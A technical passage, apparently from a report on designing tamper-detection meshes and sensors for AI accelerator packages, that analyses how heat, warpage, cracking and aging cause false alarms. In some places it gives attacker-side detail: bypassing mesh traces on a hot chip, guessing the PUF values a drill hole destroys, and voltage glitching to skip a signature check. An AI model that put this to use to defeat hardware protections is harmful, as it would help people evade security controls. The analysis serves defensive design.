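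The cooling system also changes. Ahmad and colleagues describe tests by TSMC, which makes most AI chips, that used water at 40 °C. If an operator raised the supply from 30 °C to 40 °C to save on chillers, every package would run about 10 °C hotter from then on. A new type of cooler can also change how temperature varies across the package. When Microsoft etched coolant channels into the silicon of an Nvidia GH200, the thermal resistance between GPU and coolant fell by 51–60%, but the HBM, still under a cold plate, improved by only 27–37%. A baseline recorded with the old cooler no longer describes the package after such a change.

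Some normal events look like the start of an attack. For example, a technician removes the cooler during a repair, as an attacker would before drilling. Removing it releases the clamping force, lets the package bend freely and breaks the layer of thermal interface material. No measurement of heat or bending can distinguish the repair from the attack, so the sensor needs other evidence that the work was authorised.

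Solder reflow causes the largest temperature swing. In *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2023) put test packages through five passes at 245 °C and one at 260 °C. A package may go through reflow again after leaving the factory if a repair shop replaces it or a neighbouring part on the board.

A first draft of the normal range could look like this. The cold-start, coolant and shipping rows are assumptions that a specifier should replace with the operator's and carrier's own limits.

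| Condition | Range to allow for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chip, steady load | 53 ± 2 °C | *ClusterBench* |
| Air-cooled chip, steady load | 50–72 °C | *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* |
| Hottest chip before it slows down | about 85 °C | the same, for the V100 |
| HBM | up to about 95 °C | usual rating |
| Difference between two dies in a package | 5–10 °C | *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, for the MI250 |
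| Idle to full load | 20–40 °C | estimate above |
| Change in coolant supply | 10 °C | assumption |
| Cold start | from 15 °C | assumption |
| Storage and shipping, unpowered | −40 to 70 °C | assumption |
| Solder reflow | 245–260 °C, up to six passes | Hou and colleagues |

The range of recorded conditions will probably have to widen. The Heterogeneous Integration Roadmap from the engineering association IEEE (2026) lists power densities of 1–3 watts per square millimetre for advanced packages in 2026 and 3–6 in 2028, so a sensor qualified on today's accelerators may not suit their replacements.

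### Why heating bends a package

Thermal expansion mismatch is the difference in how much bonded materials grow when heated. You can see its size by laying a piece of silicon on a piece of substrate with their centres aligned and heating both by 80 °C.

Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree. A point on it 35 mm from the centre therefore moves outward by

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 80 × 35 mm ≈ 0.008 mm

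or about 8 micrometres. The substrate, at about 16 parts per million, moves 45 micrometres at the same distance. If the two could slide freely, points that started out together would end up about 36 micrometres apart. The general formula is

δ = (α₂ − α₁) × ΔT × r

where α₁ and α₂ are the two expansion coefficients, ΔT is the temperature change and r is the distance from the centre. The difference in strain, δ/r, is about 0.1%. Because δ grows with r, the corners of a large interposer suffer most. Hou and colleagues list this distance, which packaging engineers call the distance to the neutral point, among the main reliability problems of large packages.

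Published thermal expansion coefficients vary with the material and the supplier. Semiconductor Engineering's *Mitigating Warpage In Multi-Chiplet Systems* gives 2.6 parts per million for silicon, 16.7 for copper and 11–17 for FR4, a common circuit-board laminate. *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package* (Yip, Tsai and colleagues, 2023), from the chip designer MediaTek, uses about 4 for a silicon interposer, 15 for the substrate and 20 for the underfill between them.

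Solder joins the two materials, so they can't slide freely. In the designs that Yip and colleagues simulated, the bumps between interposer and substrate were only 60–90 micrometres tall. A sideways movement of 36 micrometres would shear them by about half their height, and ordinary solder wouldn't survive many such movements. Underfill prevents this by gluing the surfaces together. The silicon and the substrate then have to expand by almost the same amount, so heating stretches the silicon and compresses the substrate. Because these opposing forces act at different heights in the stack, the stack bends.

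The simplest way to estimate the bending is the two-layer model that the engineer Stephen Timoshenko published in 1925 for bimetal strips. The curvature is

κ = 6 Δα ΔT (1 + m)² / { h [3(1 + m)² + (1 + mn)(m² + 1/(mn))] }

Here Δα is the difference in expansion coefficients, h is the total thickness, m is the thickness of the silicon divided by that of the substrate, and n is the stiffness of the silicon divided by that of the substrate. Over a width L, the centre ends up higher or lower than the edges by about

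w = κL²/8

A temperature change of 80 °C bends 0.8 mm of silicon (stiffness 130 gigapascals) on 2 mm of substrate (25 gigapascals) to a radius of about 1.8 metres. This curvature produces a height difference of about 110 micrometres across a 40 mm module.

The model treats the silicon as covering the whole substrate and ignores the lid, the stiffener (a metal ring glued around the edge) and the wiring. Applied to the full 85 mm width of a MediaTek test package, with the same layer thicknesses, it predicts about 500 micrometres over 80 °C, whereas the measurements by Yip and colleagues imply about 125. The two-layer model is useful for checking the order of magnitude and the direction of a design change's effect, but it isn't accurate enough for setting a sensor's limits.

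A more detailed version, which *ATMPlace* uses as its starting point, adds the soft layer between the silicon and the substrate. Under the die, at a distance r from the centre, the displacement is

D(r) = (t Δα ΔT / 2λD) × [r²/2 − (cosh kr − 1)/(k² cosh kl)]

with t the total thickness, l the half-width of the die, λ the combined compliance of the layers (how easily they stretch and bend) and the D on the right the stiffness of the stack against bending. The r²/2 term is the same parabola as in the two-layer model. The other term reduces the bending near the die's edge, where the underfill shears instead of passing on the full force, and k sets how narrow that zone is. Beyond the die the substrate carries on in a nearly straight line.

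*ATMPlace* notes that two- and three-layer models lose accuracy on packages with complex stacks and uneven heating. Its own model keeps the parabolic shape around each die but fits the coefficients to detailed simulations of the same package, which reduces the average error against those simulations to about 2.5 micrometres. Resins also soften and flow, so treating them as purely elastic can make predicted warpage significantly wrong, according to IEEE's roadmap.

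### How far real packages bend

The clearest published measurements come from packaging research. A warped package may not solder properly, so manufacturers measure warpage at room temperature and near the peak reflow temperature.

| Package | Near room temperature | Near reflow | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yip and colleagues, 85 × 85 mm, eight HBM stacks | 198 µm convex | 153 µm concave at 250 °C | not stated |
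| Yip and colleagues, 85 × 85 mm, four HBM stacks and four blank dies | 250 µm convex | 173 µm concave at 250 °C | not stated |
| Hou and colleagues, 91 × 91 mm, with lid | 65 µm | about 150 µm at 240 °C | not stated |
| Hou and colleagues, 91 × 91 mm, with stiffener ring | under 200 µm | under 120 µm at 240 °C | not stated |

Chip Scale Review (2024), a trade magazine, describes a more extreme case, a package with chiplets on an interposer made of thin wiring layers instead of solid silicon. Engineers measured the package's shape throughout a reflow cycle with shadow moiré, an optical method that determines height from the fringes formed by shining light through a fine grating onto the surface. The package was 213 micrometres convex at the start, 736 micrometres concave at 275 °C, and 277 micrometres convex after cooling.

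Packages will get bigger, and Intel exhibited a 240 by 240 mm sample at a packaging conference in 2026. Ahmad and colleagues saw it there and describe its warpage as severe, but they give no figure.

Both packages that Yip and colleagues measured switch from convex to concave between the two temperatures. If the change were linear, the 85 mm packages would be flat at about 155 °C. That is close to the temperature at which typical underfills cure, which makes sense because the curing resin locks the layers together and the package bends as it cools from there. An accelerator at 60 °C is therefore flatter than the same accelerator switched off, and its package may bend more in storage or shipping than at any other time in its working life.

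Warpage at reflow gives little direct information about movement in service, because the package's temperature changes by more than 200 °C in the oven but by perhaps 20–40 °C between idle and full load. Design limits on warpage don't describe that movement either. Sharma, Doppa and colleagues (2025) write in *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* that packages can tolerate some warpage, but that too much can crack chiplets, deform the substrate and misalign parts. A tamper sensor has to be calibrated to the package's usual movement, which may be much smaller than a limit set to prevent such damage.

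Measurements by Yip and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much a package bends as its temperature changes. Their two packages moved by 351 and 423 micrometres over 225 °C, or 1.6–1.9 micrometres per degree. At that rate, a swing of 20–40 °C would move the package by about 30–75 micrometres. At −40 °C in a cargo hold, it would bend about 100 micrometres more than at room temperature. These figures are for a loose package heated evenly. In a server, the circuit board and the clamped cooler resist the bending, while uneven heating causes additional bending.

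*ATMPlace* simulates how packages bend in operation. Across ten designs and several die arrangements, the simulated bending ranges from about 15 to 147 micrometres, though some of the designs reach temperatures above 140 °C, which no real accelerator would tolerate. One case with more realistic temperatures has six dies on a 55 by 52 mm interposer, peaks at 65 °C and bends by 84 micrometres. The simulations calculate bending from the temperature rise above a reference, so the 84 micrometres is better read as movement than as total curvature. It is slightly more than the estimate from the MediaTek packages.

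Temperature alone didn't determine the bending in that case. Other arrangements of the same six dies peaked between 64 °C and 68 °C but bent by 72 to 105 micrometres. A coefficient measured on one accelerator model therefore predicts bending poorly on another. It may also be unreliable, to a lesser degree, when a different workload on the same accelerator heats different dies.

A mesh designer needs this movement expressed as strain. An 84-micrometre bend over 55 mm stretches or compresses a surface 1.4 mm from the middle of the stack by about 0.03%. The substrate also expands by about 0.06% when it warms by 40 °C. How these strains change a mesh's readings depends on its material and layout.

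### Underfill cracks from repeated cycling

A package can also crack without anyone touching it. Yip and colleagues compared two test vehicles, which are trial packages built to find weaknesses before production. Each had an 85 by 85 mm substrate with two interposers, and each interposer carried a large processor die. The first vehicle had four HBM stacks on each interposer, while the second had two HBM stacks and two blank silicon dies that filled the corners.

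Yip and colleagues cycled both test vehicles between −40 °C and 125 °C. After 200 cycles, the underfill between interposer and substrate had cracked at the interposer's corner in the vehicle with blank dies. The vehicle with HBM in every position passed 1,000 cycles. The blank dies seem to have done worse because an HBM stack contains resin and expands more than solid silicon, so its expansion is closer to the substrate's. In the simulations, the blank dies raised stress at the corner by only 4%.

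A difference that small suggests the design had little margin. The cracked units support this, because most of them had unusually short solder bumps, and in simulation, cutting the bump height from 90 to 60 micrometres raised the corner stress by 16%. Ordinary variation on one production line could therefore determine which packages crack. MediaTek then made the bumps taller and thinned the interposer from 100 to 50 micrometres, which cut the simulated stress by 20%, and the vehicle with blank dies passed 1,000 cycles.

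Amkor, which assembles chips for other companies, had a similar problem in a different place. In *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV-based Heterogeneous Package*, Jung, Pham and colleagues (2025) cycled a 72 by 72 mm package with a metal lid between −65 °C and 125 °C. The package contained a dummy processor and two dummy HBM stacks on a silicon interposer. Ultrasound scans showed damage, and cross-sections confirmed cracks in the underfill between the processor and the interposer, at the processor's corner. The paper doesn't report how many cycles this took.

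The remedy was an underfill that stays rigid to a higher temperature and a softer lid adhesive, which together cut the simulated stress by 39%. The new version passed the same test but bent more than the old one, because the old, stiffer adhesive had held the substrate flatter while putting more stress on the corners. A package designed not to crack may therefore give a tamper sensor more movement to correct for. In further simulations, a stiffener ring with stiff adhesive gave about the same low stress with less bending.

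Other large packages have done better. TSMC (2021) reported that a 91 mm square test package passed 3,000 cycles between −40 °C and 125 °C, and 5,000 cycles between 0 °C and 100 °C when mounted on a board. Hou and colleagues, also at TSMC, tested two samples of their newer design for 850 cycles over the wider range, and both passed. Two samples are weak evidence about a fleet, though, because both would pass about one time in twenty even if only 22% of such packages could survive 850 cycles.

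These tests are much harsher than normal use. A 165 °C swing strains the underfill at least four times as much as a job starting and stopping, so 200 chamber cycles are not equivalent to 200 job starts. Converting between them requires acceleration formulas, which belong in the sensor's own test plan. But the tests do show that a healthy package is likely to fail at the corners of the dies and interposers. The reading from a sensor element in one of those corners would change suddenly when a crack reached it.

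An underfill crack usually has no immediate effect on how the chip works, because the solder joints still conduct. However, it shifts more load onto the nearby joints and shortens their life. An accelerator that nobody has opened could therefore compute correctly for months with a crack in its package that could trigger a false tamper alarm.

### Slow changes in resin, moisture and thermal grease

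**Creep and stress relaxation.** Underfill and lid adhesive are polymers, which slowly deform under a constant load (creep). When they are held in a fixed shape, the stress inside them slowly falls (stress relaxation). Both happen faster as the resin warms toward its glass transition temperature, where it changes from a glassy solid to a rubbery one.

A package leaves the factory with stress locked in from curing and from cooling after reflow. IEEE's roadmap criticises simulations that assume a new package has no stress, and calls that assumption increasingly untenable for advanced designs. A tamper sensor's readings will probably drift fastest while the package is new, as this stress relaxes. If relaxation lowered by 5 °C the temperature at which the MediaTek packages are flat, their shape at any given working temperature would change permanently by about 8–9 micrometres. It would be sensible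 to run a package hot for some days before recording its baseline, and to record it again after the first few months.

**Moisture.** Resins absorb water from the air and swell by about 0.1% when saturated, similar to the free thermal strain in the earlier example. In a typical epoxy at 30 °C, water takes about a month to penetrate one millimetre, and near 85 °C it moves roughly ten times faster. A busy accelerator therefore dries out and stays dry, while a spare on a shelf slowly absorbs moisture. After the spare is installed in a server, its readings may drift for days as it dries, even if the temperature correction works perfectly.

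Sealing a sensor against moisture helps only if the seal also survives bending. According to Ahmad and colleagues, TSMC faced a similar problem with liquid cooling inside the package and had to develop new sealants to contain the coolant as the package warped.

**Delamination** is the separation of two bonded layers, such as underfill from silicon. Moisture makes it more likely, because water trapped at an interface turns to vapour during reflow and can push the layers apart. Manufacturers test for this by soaking packages in humid air before a simulated reflow. Yip and colleagues did this and also held packages at 110 °C and 85% humidity for 264 hours. No version failed either test. Once a layer has separated, cycling tends to extend the gap.

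**Thermal interface material.** As a package flexes, the gap between it and the cooler opens and closes, and each cycle can push a little grease out at the sides, a process called pump-out. Grease can also dry out as its oil separates from the solid particles. *Design of a Metrology Tool to Evaluate Degradation of Thermal Greases* (Bimali, Kulkarni and Marconnet, 2026) describes an instrument that tests greases as the surfaces around them bend, to study how warpage contributes to this degradation.

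Metal interfaces have a similar problem. Pure indium would melt during reflow, so manufacturers add silver. Semiconductor Engineering reports an Amkor study in which alloys with less silver lost more coverage of the die, and the package and die bent more at high temperature.

Losing even a thin layer of grease matters at high power. A 50-micrometre layer with a conductivity of 5 watts per metre per degree, covering 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, has a temperature drop of about 7.5 °C across it at 1,200 watts. If its resistance doubles, the die runs 7.5 °C hotter at the same power. A sensor that estimates temperature from power draw would misread the extra heat as a change in the package, while one with a thermometer beside it would mostly correct for it.

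The transistors age too, so sensors on the die drift for reasons that have nothing to do with the package around them.

### Which changes reverse and which stay

If a change is reversible, the accelerator can wait, return to a known temperature and repeat the sensor measurement. A lasting change will still appear in the repeat measurement, and only a new baseline or an inspection can settle what it was.

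| Change | Time scale | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bending and expansion from load or coolant | seconds to minutes | mostly reverses when the temperature returns |
| Shift in shape after solder reflow | one pass | partly stays |
| Moisture uptake | days to months | reverses on drying, unless it has caused delamination |
| Creep and stress relaxation | weeks to years | stays |
| Underfill cracks and delamination | a sudden start, then slow growth | stays |
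| Grease pump-out and drying | months to years | stays until a technician replaces the grease |
| Cooler removed and refitted | minutes | mostly reverses, with a new pattern of contact |

Reflow measurements in Chip Scale Review show both temporary and lasting changes in a package's shape. The package moved 949 micrometres on heating and was 64 micrometres more convex after cooling than before heating. About 7% of the movement therefore remained, so a baseline recorded before reflow would have been wrong from the start.

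Cracks can be harder to classify than the table suggests. As the package warms and flattens, the faces of a crack may press together, so a reading that was abnormal at 25 °C may look healthy at 60 °C. A sensor that normally measures only while the accelerator is busy could miss the crack for months and then raise an alarm during the first long shutdown. Measuring at several temperatures during both heating and cooling would show this pattern early. A healthy package also gives slightly different readings during heating and cooling, because its resins respond to temperature changes with a delay, and the baseline has to record that difference too.

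## Choosing a mesh or coating that tolerates temperature and strain

Designers can reduce the effect of heat and bending on a mesh's reading by choosing carefully what to measure and what to compare it with.

### Why a single copper trace isn't enough

The resistance of a trace is

R = ρL/A

where ρ is the metal's resistivity, L the trace's length and A its cross-section. For copper, warming by 80 K adds about 31%, or 0.39% per kelvin (the same step as one degree Celsius). Stretching the trace by 0.1% matters far less. The trace becomes 0.1% longer and, because its volume hardly changes, its cross-section shrinks by about 0.1%, so the resistance rises by about 0.2%.

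Suppose a mesh has a resistance of 100 ohms at 25 °C, and its package can be anywhere between 15 °C and 95 °C. The resistance of a healthy mesh will range from 96 to 127 ohms, and fixed alarm limits have to allow that whole range. An attacker could then bypass almost a quarter of the trace while the chip is at 95 °C, and the alarm would not go off until the chip cooled. If the designer narrowed the limits to 1% on either side of 100 ohms, a healthy package would raise a false alarm after warming by 2.6 K from 25 °C.

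Correcting for temperature with a thermometer reading that is off by 2 K leaves the resistance off by 0.8%, and the die and the substrate can differ by more than 2 K just after the load changes.

Comparing two matched traces works better. The designer connects them in series across a voltage V and measures the voltage at the point where they meet:

V_mid = V × R₂ / (R₁ + R₂)

If both traces warm by 80 K, both resistances rise by 31% and their ratio stays the same. A Wheatstone bridge adds a second pair of resistors as a reference, so the circuit can amplify a small difference instead of measuring a large voltage precisely. If R₁ alone changes by a small fraction δ, the midpoint voltage changes by about Vδ/4, where V is the voltage across the pair. At 1 volt, bypassing 1% of one trace changes the midpoint voltage by 2.5 millivolts.

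The circuit can't cancel a temperature difference between the traces. If one is 2 K warmer, δ is 0.78% and the midpoint moves by about 2 millivolts, as if someone had bypassed 0.8% of the cooler trace, which is 12 millimetres of a 1.5-metre trace.

The remedy is to run the two traces side by side. If the temperature varies by 10 °C across 40 mm of the package, traces 0.2 mm apart differ by only 0.05 °C, which has the same effect as bypassing 0.3 mm of trace. The same layout handles bending, since neighbouring traces in one layer stretch almost equally. If one trace were on top of the package and the other underneath, a 0.03% bending strain would lengthen one and shorten the other, making their resistances differ by about 0.12%.

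However, a paired sensor misses an attacker who bypasses the same share of both traces, because this does not change the midpoint. The sensor should therefore also check the total resistance against wide limits.

Another option is an alloy such as constantan, a copper-nickel mixture whose resistance changes by only about 0.3% over 80 K. Its resistance responds to strain about as much as copper's does, so strain would then change the resistance nearly as much as temperature does. Constantan would also need a special manufacturing process.

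### Cracks that look like cuts

A continuity check can't distinguish a trace that an attacker cut from one that cracked through repeated heating and cooling. Both are open circuits.

Smooth bending probably won't break a trace. By the usual fatigue curves, copper foil survives many millions of cycles at a strain of 0.1%, over three times the bending strain estimated earlier. Concentrated strain is the greater danger. Suppose an underfill crack reaches the substrate and opens by 1 micrometre under a trace that has come loose from the resin over a length of 50 micrometres. The loose section is then strained by 2%, and copper would last only a few hundred cycles at that level. An accelerator that pauses 80 times a day would reach that number within a week.

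Assembly can also crack traces. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), built and measured 115 flexible covers for circuit boards. The team attributes outlying readings from a few covers to tiny cracks in the copper where it had folded the flaps too tightly.

A trace's resistance rises very little until a crack cuts all the way through it. A crack across 90% of the width of a 100-micrometre trace adds about as much resistance as 0.25 mm of extra length. In a 1.5-metre trace, warming by 0.04 K causes the same increase.

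Keeping sharp turns and layer-to-layer connections away from die corners should prevent some cracks, but leaving the corners uncovered would give an attacker a place to drill. Comparing layers may be a better way to cut false alarms. The covers have two layers of copper, each with tracks and gaps 100 micrometres wide, so a 300-micrometre drill breaks at least one track in each layer. A fatigue crack can start in just one layer. An open circuit in a single layer near a die corner is therefore weaker evidence of tampering than open circuits in both layers at a point where their tracks cross, although a patient attacker could remove one layer at a time.

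### Measuring capacitance between crossing tracks

Immler and colleagues chose capacitance because an attacker can measure a resistive trace and replace it with a matching resistor, but would find it much harder to imitate such small capacitances. Nearby objects also affect the reading, so the sensor can respond to damage outside its own tracks.

The design also serves as a PUF. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, analyse data from the same 115 covers. Each cover has 16 driven electrodes in one copper layer and 16 receiving electrodes in another, separated by a thin polyimide film. Every driven electrode crosses every receiving one, which gives 256 capacitances. Grounded copper shields on both sides keep out electrical interference, and Garb and colleagues write that the measurement isn't reliable without them.

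The 256 raw values depend on manufacturing conditions that all covers from a batch share. The circuit therefore measures two neighbouring driven electrodes against one receiving electrode and records the difference. Eight pairs and 16 receivers give 128 differences. The key comes from random variation in these differences, typically about 30 femtofarads, which is less than a thousandth of the nominal 40 to 50 picofarads at a crossing.

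Pairing cancels the effect of heat here much as it does in a bridge. Garb and colleagues compared readings at temperatures from −20 °C to 60 °C with a reference at 20 °C. The circuit measures in points of 0.0134 femtofarads, on a scale from −10,000 to +10,000. Most values stayed within 700 points of the reference, and the largest shift was 1,500 points, at 60 °C. That is about 20 femtofarads, or 0.04% of the nominal capacitance. The resistance of a single copper trace would change by about 16% between 20 °C and 60 °C.

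But the key depends on the small differences, and compared with those, the shifts are large.

| Quantity | Points |
|---|---|
| Noise in a single reading (standard deviation) | 129 |
| Noise after averaging ten readings | 39 |
| Most shifts between −20 °C and 60 °C | up to 700 |
| Largest shift, at 60 °C | 1,500 |
| Spread of healthy values between covers and positions (standard deviation) | 2,241 |
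| Increase in that spread from heat | 207 |
| Increase in that spread from a drill hole | 787 |

Immler and colleagues measured the effect of averaging repeated readings. Ten readings take about 0.4 seconds, which is fast enough at start-up but slow for catching an attack in progress.

Before using the values, the circuit normalises them by subtracting the average of each group of 16 that share a pair of driven electrodes. This removes offsets caused by uneven copper thickness and any heat shift common to the group, but also part of the evidence of an attack. A 300-micrometre drill hole raised the standard deviation of the raw values by 3,295 points but that of the normalised values by only 787. The hole also pushed some raw values outside the measuring range, but undamaged covers can produce out-of-range values too, so such a value doesn't prove an attack.

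The device turns a reading into a key by quantisation, which means dividing the range into intervals and recording which one each value falls in. Garb and colleagues describe an earlier choice of 40 intervals, each 500 points wide. At the factory, the device also stores an offset that moves each value to the middle of its interval, 250 points from either border. Noise of 129 points would push about 5% of values over a border in a single reading, or six or seven of the 128. Averaging ten readings almost eliminates those errors, but it doesn't reduce a shift caused by heat, which is the same in all ten. A shift of 700 points moves a value into the next interval, and a shift of 1,500 points moves it three intervals away.

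### When error correction repairs the attack

A key has to be exactly right, so the device needs an error-correcting code. At the factory, it picks a random secret and adds redundancy to produce a codeword of 128 symbols. It then adds the interval numbers from the mesh to this codeword and stores the sum. At each start-up, it measures the mesh again and subtracts the new interval numbers from the stored sum. This leaves the codeword, with an error wherever a value has moved to another interval. The code corrects the errors, and the device tests the resulting key by trying to decrypt its other secrets. If that fails, it raises an alarm and erases them. A healthy cover can therefore cause the same lockout as a drilled one if heat moves more values than the code can correct.

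A stronger error-correcting code would tolerate more heat, but it could also correct the errors caused by drilling. According to *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025), a hole destroys 23 of the 128 values. Eight of these depend on the broken receiving electrode and 16 on the broken driven electrode, with one depending on both. Every cover has the same layout, so the attacker knows which values are missing.

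Knowing which symbols the hole destroyed helps a lot, because an ordinary code that can correct 12 errors in unknown places can fill in up to 24 symbols in known places, enough to rebuild everything the hole destroyed. Heat causes far more than 12 errors. If 95% of the shifts at 60 °C are within 700 points and follow a bell curve, about 60 of the 128 values would leave their intervals. No ordinary code could correct that many errors without also repairing a drill hole.

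Ignoring the values that move most doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker could then drill in the areas the device no longer measures. Using more intervals doesn't help either. When Garb and colleagues converted the intervals into bits in the usual way, the error rates at 60 °C and after drilling were distinguishable up to 64 intervals but converged beyond that.

*Limited-magnitude codes* correct errors based on their size rather than their number. Heat shifts many values slightly, while a hole shifts some of them a lot. The code corrects a value that has moved into a neighbouring interval, but not one that has moved further. With 40 intervals, it tolerates shifts of up to 750 points, enough for most values at 60 °C. A single value that shifts by 1,500 points would still cause a lockout.

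The designer could make the code correct shifts of three intervals, but this would make the missing values much easier to guess. An attacker's best guess for each missing value is the middle of the bell curve, which hits the exact interval about 9% of the time. Guessing all 23 missing values exactly takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts, which agrees with the 80 bits that Garb and colleagues say a hole removes. If the code corrects shifts of one interval either way, 2⁴⁴ attempts are enough. If it corrects shifts of three, about 2¹⁹ are enough, or roughly half a million. This rough calculation leaves out any information that leaks from the stored data, which would help the attacker further.

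**Wiretap codes** protect a message sent over a good line from an eavesdropper listening on a noisier one. Garb and colleagues treat a healthy cover as the good line and a drilled cover as the noisier one. They use polar codes, which combine the 128 symbols so that some positions become almost free of errors and others almost useless. Positions that even a healthy device can't read reliably hold a fixed value, and positions that an attacker could also read hold random digits. The secret goes into the positions that a healthy device can read and an attacker can't.

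Garb and colleagues simulated 100,000 covers, based on the measured distributions, to determine which positions were reliable for a healthy cover and which an attacker could read. Their preferred version, with eight intervals, had 102 reliable positions, giving a 306-bit secret. An attacker could read 22 of them and, by the team's calculation, would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to work out the rest, which is equivalent to 100 bits of security.

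In these simulations, stricter reliability requirements reduced security. When Garb and colleagues accepted positions that failed up to 1% of the time, the calculated security was 158 bits. Limiting the failure rate to one in a million lowered it to 100 bits.

Their code uses intervals of equal probability because the polar code needs every symbol to be equally common. The middle intervals are therefore only about 710 points wide, which makes them sensitive to heat. The two outer intervals start about 2,580 points from the centre and have no outer border, so a value in one of them can move thousands of points without being detected. Intervals of equal width produced fewer heat errors in the same study.

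### How much security a hole really leaves

Maringer and Hiller dispute the claim of 100 bits. A hole destroys only 23 values, and with eight intervals each value holds three bits, so the attacker is missing at most 69 bits. The 100-bit figure came from adding up the error rates of the code's positions, which overstates the information lost. Some of the code's symbols are also fixed and known, so the true figure is below 69 bits.

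A general lower bound on the number of values any such scheme needs supports this. The bound assumes an attacker who drills one hole, taps the wire that carries the digital readings and gets a single copy before the device notices. For 100 bits of security and a failure rate of one in a million, a mesh needs at least 389 values, and the cover has 128. For 128 bits of security, a mesh needs at least 459 values with eight intervals, while about 1,400 are enough with four.

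Maringer and Hiller's bound matters for false lockouts because it shows how many values are needed to make key failures rare. Reducing key failures from one in a million to one in a billion raises the minimum from 459 values to 539, and the sufficient number barely changes. So a designer who already has enough values can make noise failures very rare with few extra values. But Maringer and Hiller model only noise and assume that the device has already corrected for temperature, which is the harder part on an accelerator.

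They also consider an attacker who drills more holes and measures the raw analogue signals any number of times. By averaging those signals, the attacker can get a cleaner reading than the device does. Against this attacker, the method guarantees no security with 32 or more intervals of equal probability. With four intervals, about 1,400 values are still enough, even if the holes destroy 36% of the mesh.

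Finer tracks are one way to reach that number. If a hole still destroys 18% of the values, and the number of values that fit on a given area is inversely proportional to the square of the track width, 1,400 values would need tracks about 30 micrometres wide instead of 100. Immler and colleagues write that some manufacturers offer tracks down to 25 micrometres, but that smaller structures increase the risk of manufacturing defects. A mesh with 30-micrometre tracks would also have over three times the track length, and so more places where it could crack.

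### From a circuit board to an accelerator package

Garb and colleagues designed their code for 5 °C to 35 °C, but a water-cooled accelerator under load is at about 53 °C. The device needs the key only at start-up, so it could wait to cool before reading the mesh. An idle chip cooled with water at 30 °C settles at about 33 °C. With coolant at 40 °C, it would never get below 35 °C, so a facility that raised its coolant temperature to save energy could lock out all its accelerators at the next restart.

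At 20 °C, the simulated key failure rate was between one and four per million attempts, depending on the decoder. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators, each restarting 17 times in five years, would see roughly two to seven failures. A second reading would fix most of them, but it wouldn't fix a failure caused by temperature, because the second reading would be just as far off.

If the largest shift grows in proportion to temperature, it would reach about 2,400 points at 85 °C, more than the standard deviation of the values that make up the key. The manufacturer could reduce the shift by taking the factory reading at about 50 °C instead of 20 °C, so that every temperature from 15 to 85 °C is within 35 K of it. Recording each value at two or more temperatures would be better, because the device could then correct each value using a line fitted to its own readings. The device would not need a separate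 thermometer, because it could estimate temperature from the mesh's total capacitance, which also changes with temperature.

The covers are also too thick to put between the chip and its cooler. By the earlier calculation for a plastic film, their roughly 130 micrometres of plastic and adhesive would make the chip nearly 500 °C hotter. The cooler would have to go inside the cover, as the heat sink does in Immler and colleagues' design, and the mesh would then run at a lower temperature than the die.

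A mesh in the package substrate would avoid the main heat path but would have less room. Immler and colleagues' cover is 140 mm square, and each of its 256 capacitances is the sum of about 1,800 track crossings. An 85 mm square package with the same track width has room for only about 700 crossings per capacitance. In their statistical model, the random variation is proportional to the square root of the number of crossings, so the typical difference would fall from 30 femtofarads to about 19. The noise would probably not fall, and could rise because an accelerator's power supply switches large currents nearby.

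Bending would have a larger effect in the substrate than on a board. A strain of 0.03% changes a capacitance by about 0.03–0.09%, depending on whether the mesh stretches in one direction or two. On the smaller mesh, that is 5–16 femtofarads, almost as much as the random differences that form the key. Neighbouring electrodes stretch nearly equally over most of the package, so the subtraction should remove most of this change. The subtraction will work less well near die corners, where the strain varies sharply.

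Garb and colleagues mention humidity but analyse only temperature. The permittivity of polyimide, which determines how much charge the capacitor holds, rises by roughly a fifth between dry and saturated air. If the whole film absorbed water evenly, every difference would grow by the same fifth, or about 450 points for a difference of 2,241 and over 1,000 for the largest. Dividing by the mesh's total capacitance would cancel this change, but not while water was still seeping in from the edges, which could take weeks in a mesh with solid copper shields on both sides.

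*FORTRESS* (2021), a later paper on these enclosures, describes an envelope with an embedded security sensor and addresses how to combine the separate parts into one system. A smaller sensor can be less accurate, which is why Garb and colleagues used a larger circuit for their measurements instead of an earlier 5 by 5 mm chip that was faster.

A PUF without a battery avoids one common cause of false alarms. Immler and colleagues note that battery-backed modules monitor themselves even in transit, when heat and vibration often exceed what the module will meet in service. Manufacturers therefore ship them by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. An unpowered PUF takes no readings in transit, so it can't raise an alarm then. If the journey permanently changes the mesh, the owner will still have a problem at the first start-up. The device can record a new reading and choose a new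 key after transport, but then someone has to check that nobody tampered with it on the way.

Garb and colleagues describe a coating PUF, in which a protective layer on the chip contains randomly placed particles and sensors in the chip's wiring measure their effect on capacitance from below. A thin layer with good thermal conductivity could cover a die without overheating it. But the wiring side of most accelerator dies faces down, towards the interposer, while the cooler presses on the bare back of the silicon, so the sensors would measure a coating between the solder joints and leave the back unprotected. Immler and colleagues also point out that coating every chip in a system requires custom-made components.

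A first design could reasonably put the capacitive key mesh around the board and cooler, where temperatures are mild, and use side-by-side copper traces in the substrate to detect cuts and bypasses while the chip is running. The traces would need no key or error correction, and a crack in one could start an investigation without erasing anything.

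## Using sensors on the chip itself and correcting them as they age

A mesh can't detect an attacker who leaves the package intact and disturbs the chip through its power supply or clock. A brief dip in voltage at the right moment can make a processor skip the instruction that checks a signature. The usual defence is a delay circuit on the die, also called a digital sensor. Heat and wear slow the circuit's gates, so it can raise a false alarm.

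### Measuring speed with a chain of gates

At each clock tick, the sensor sends a change of signal, called an edge, into a chain of identical gates. Flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) along the later part of the chain record how far the edge has got by the next tick. The reading of this time-to-digital converter is the number of the flip-flop the edge has reached. If the clock period is P, each gate takes a time τ, and the first n₀ gates have no flip-flops, the reading is about

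N = P/τ − n₀

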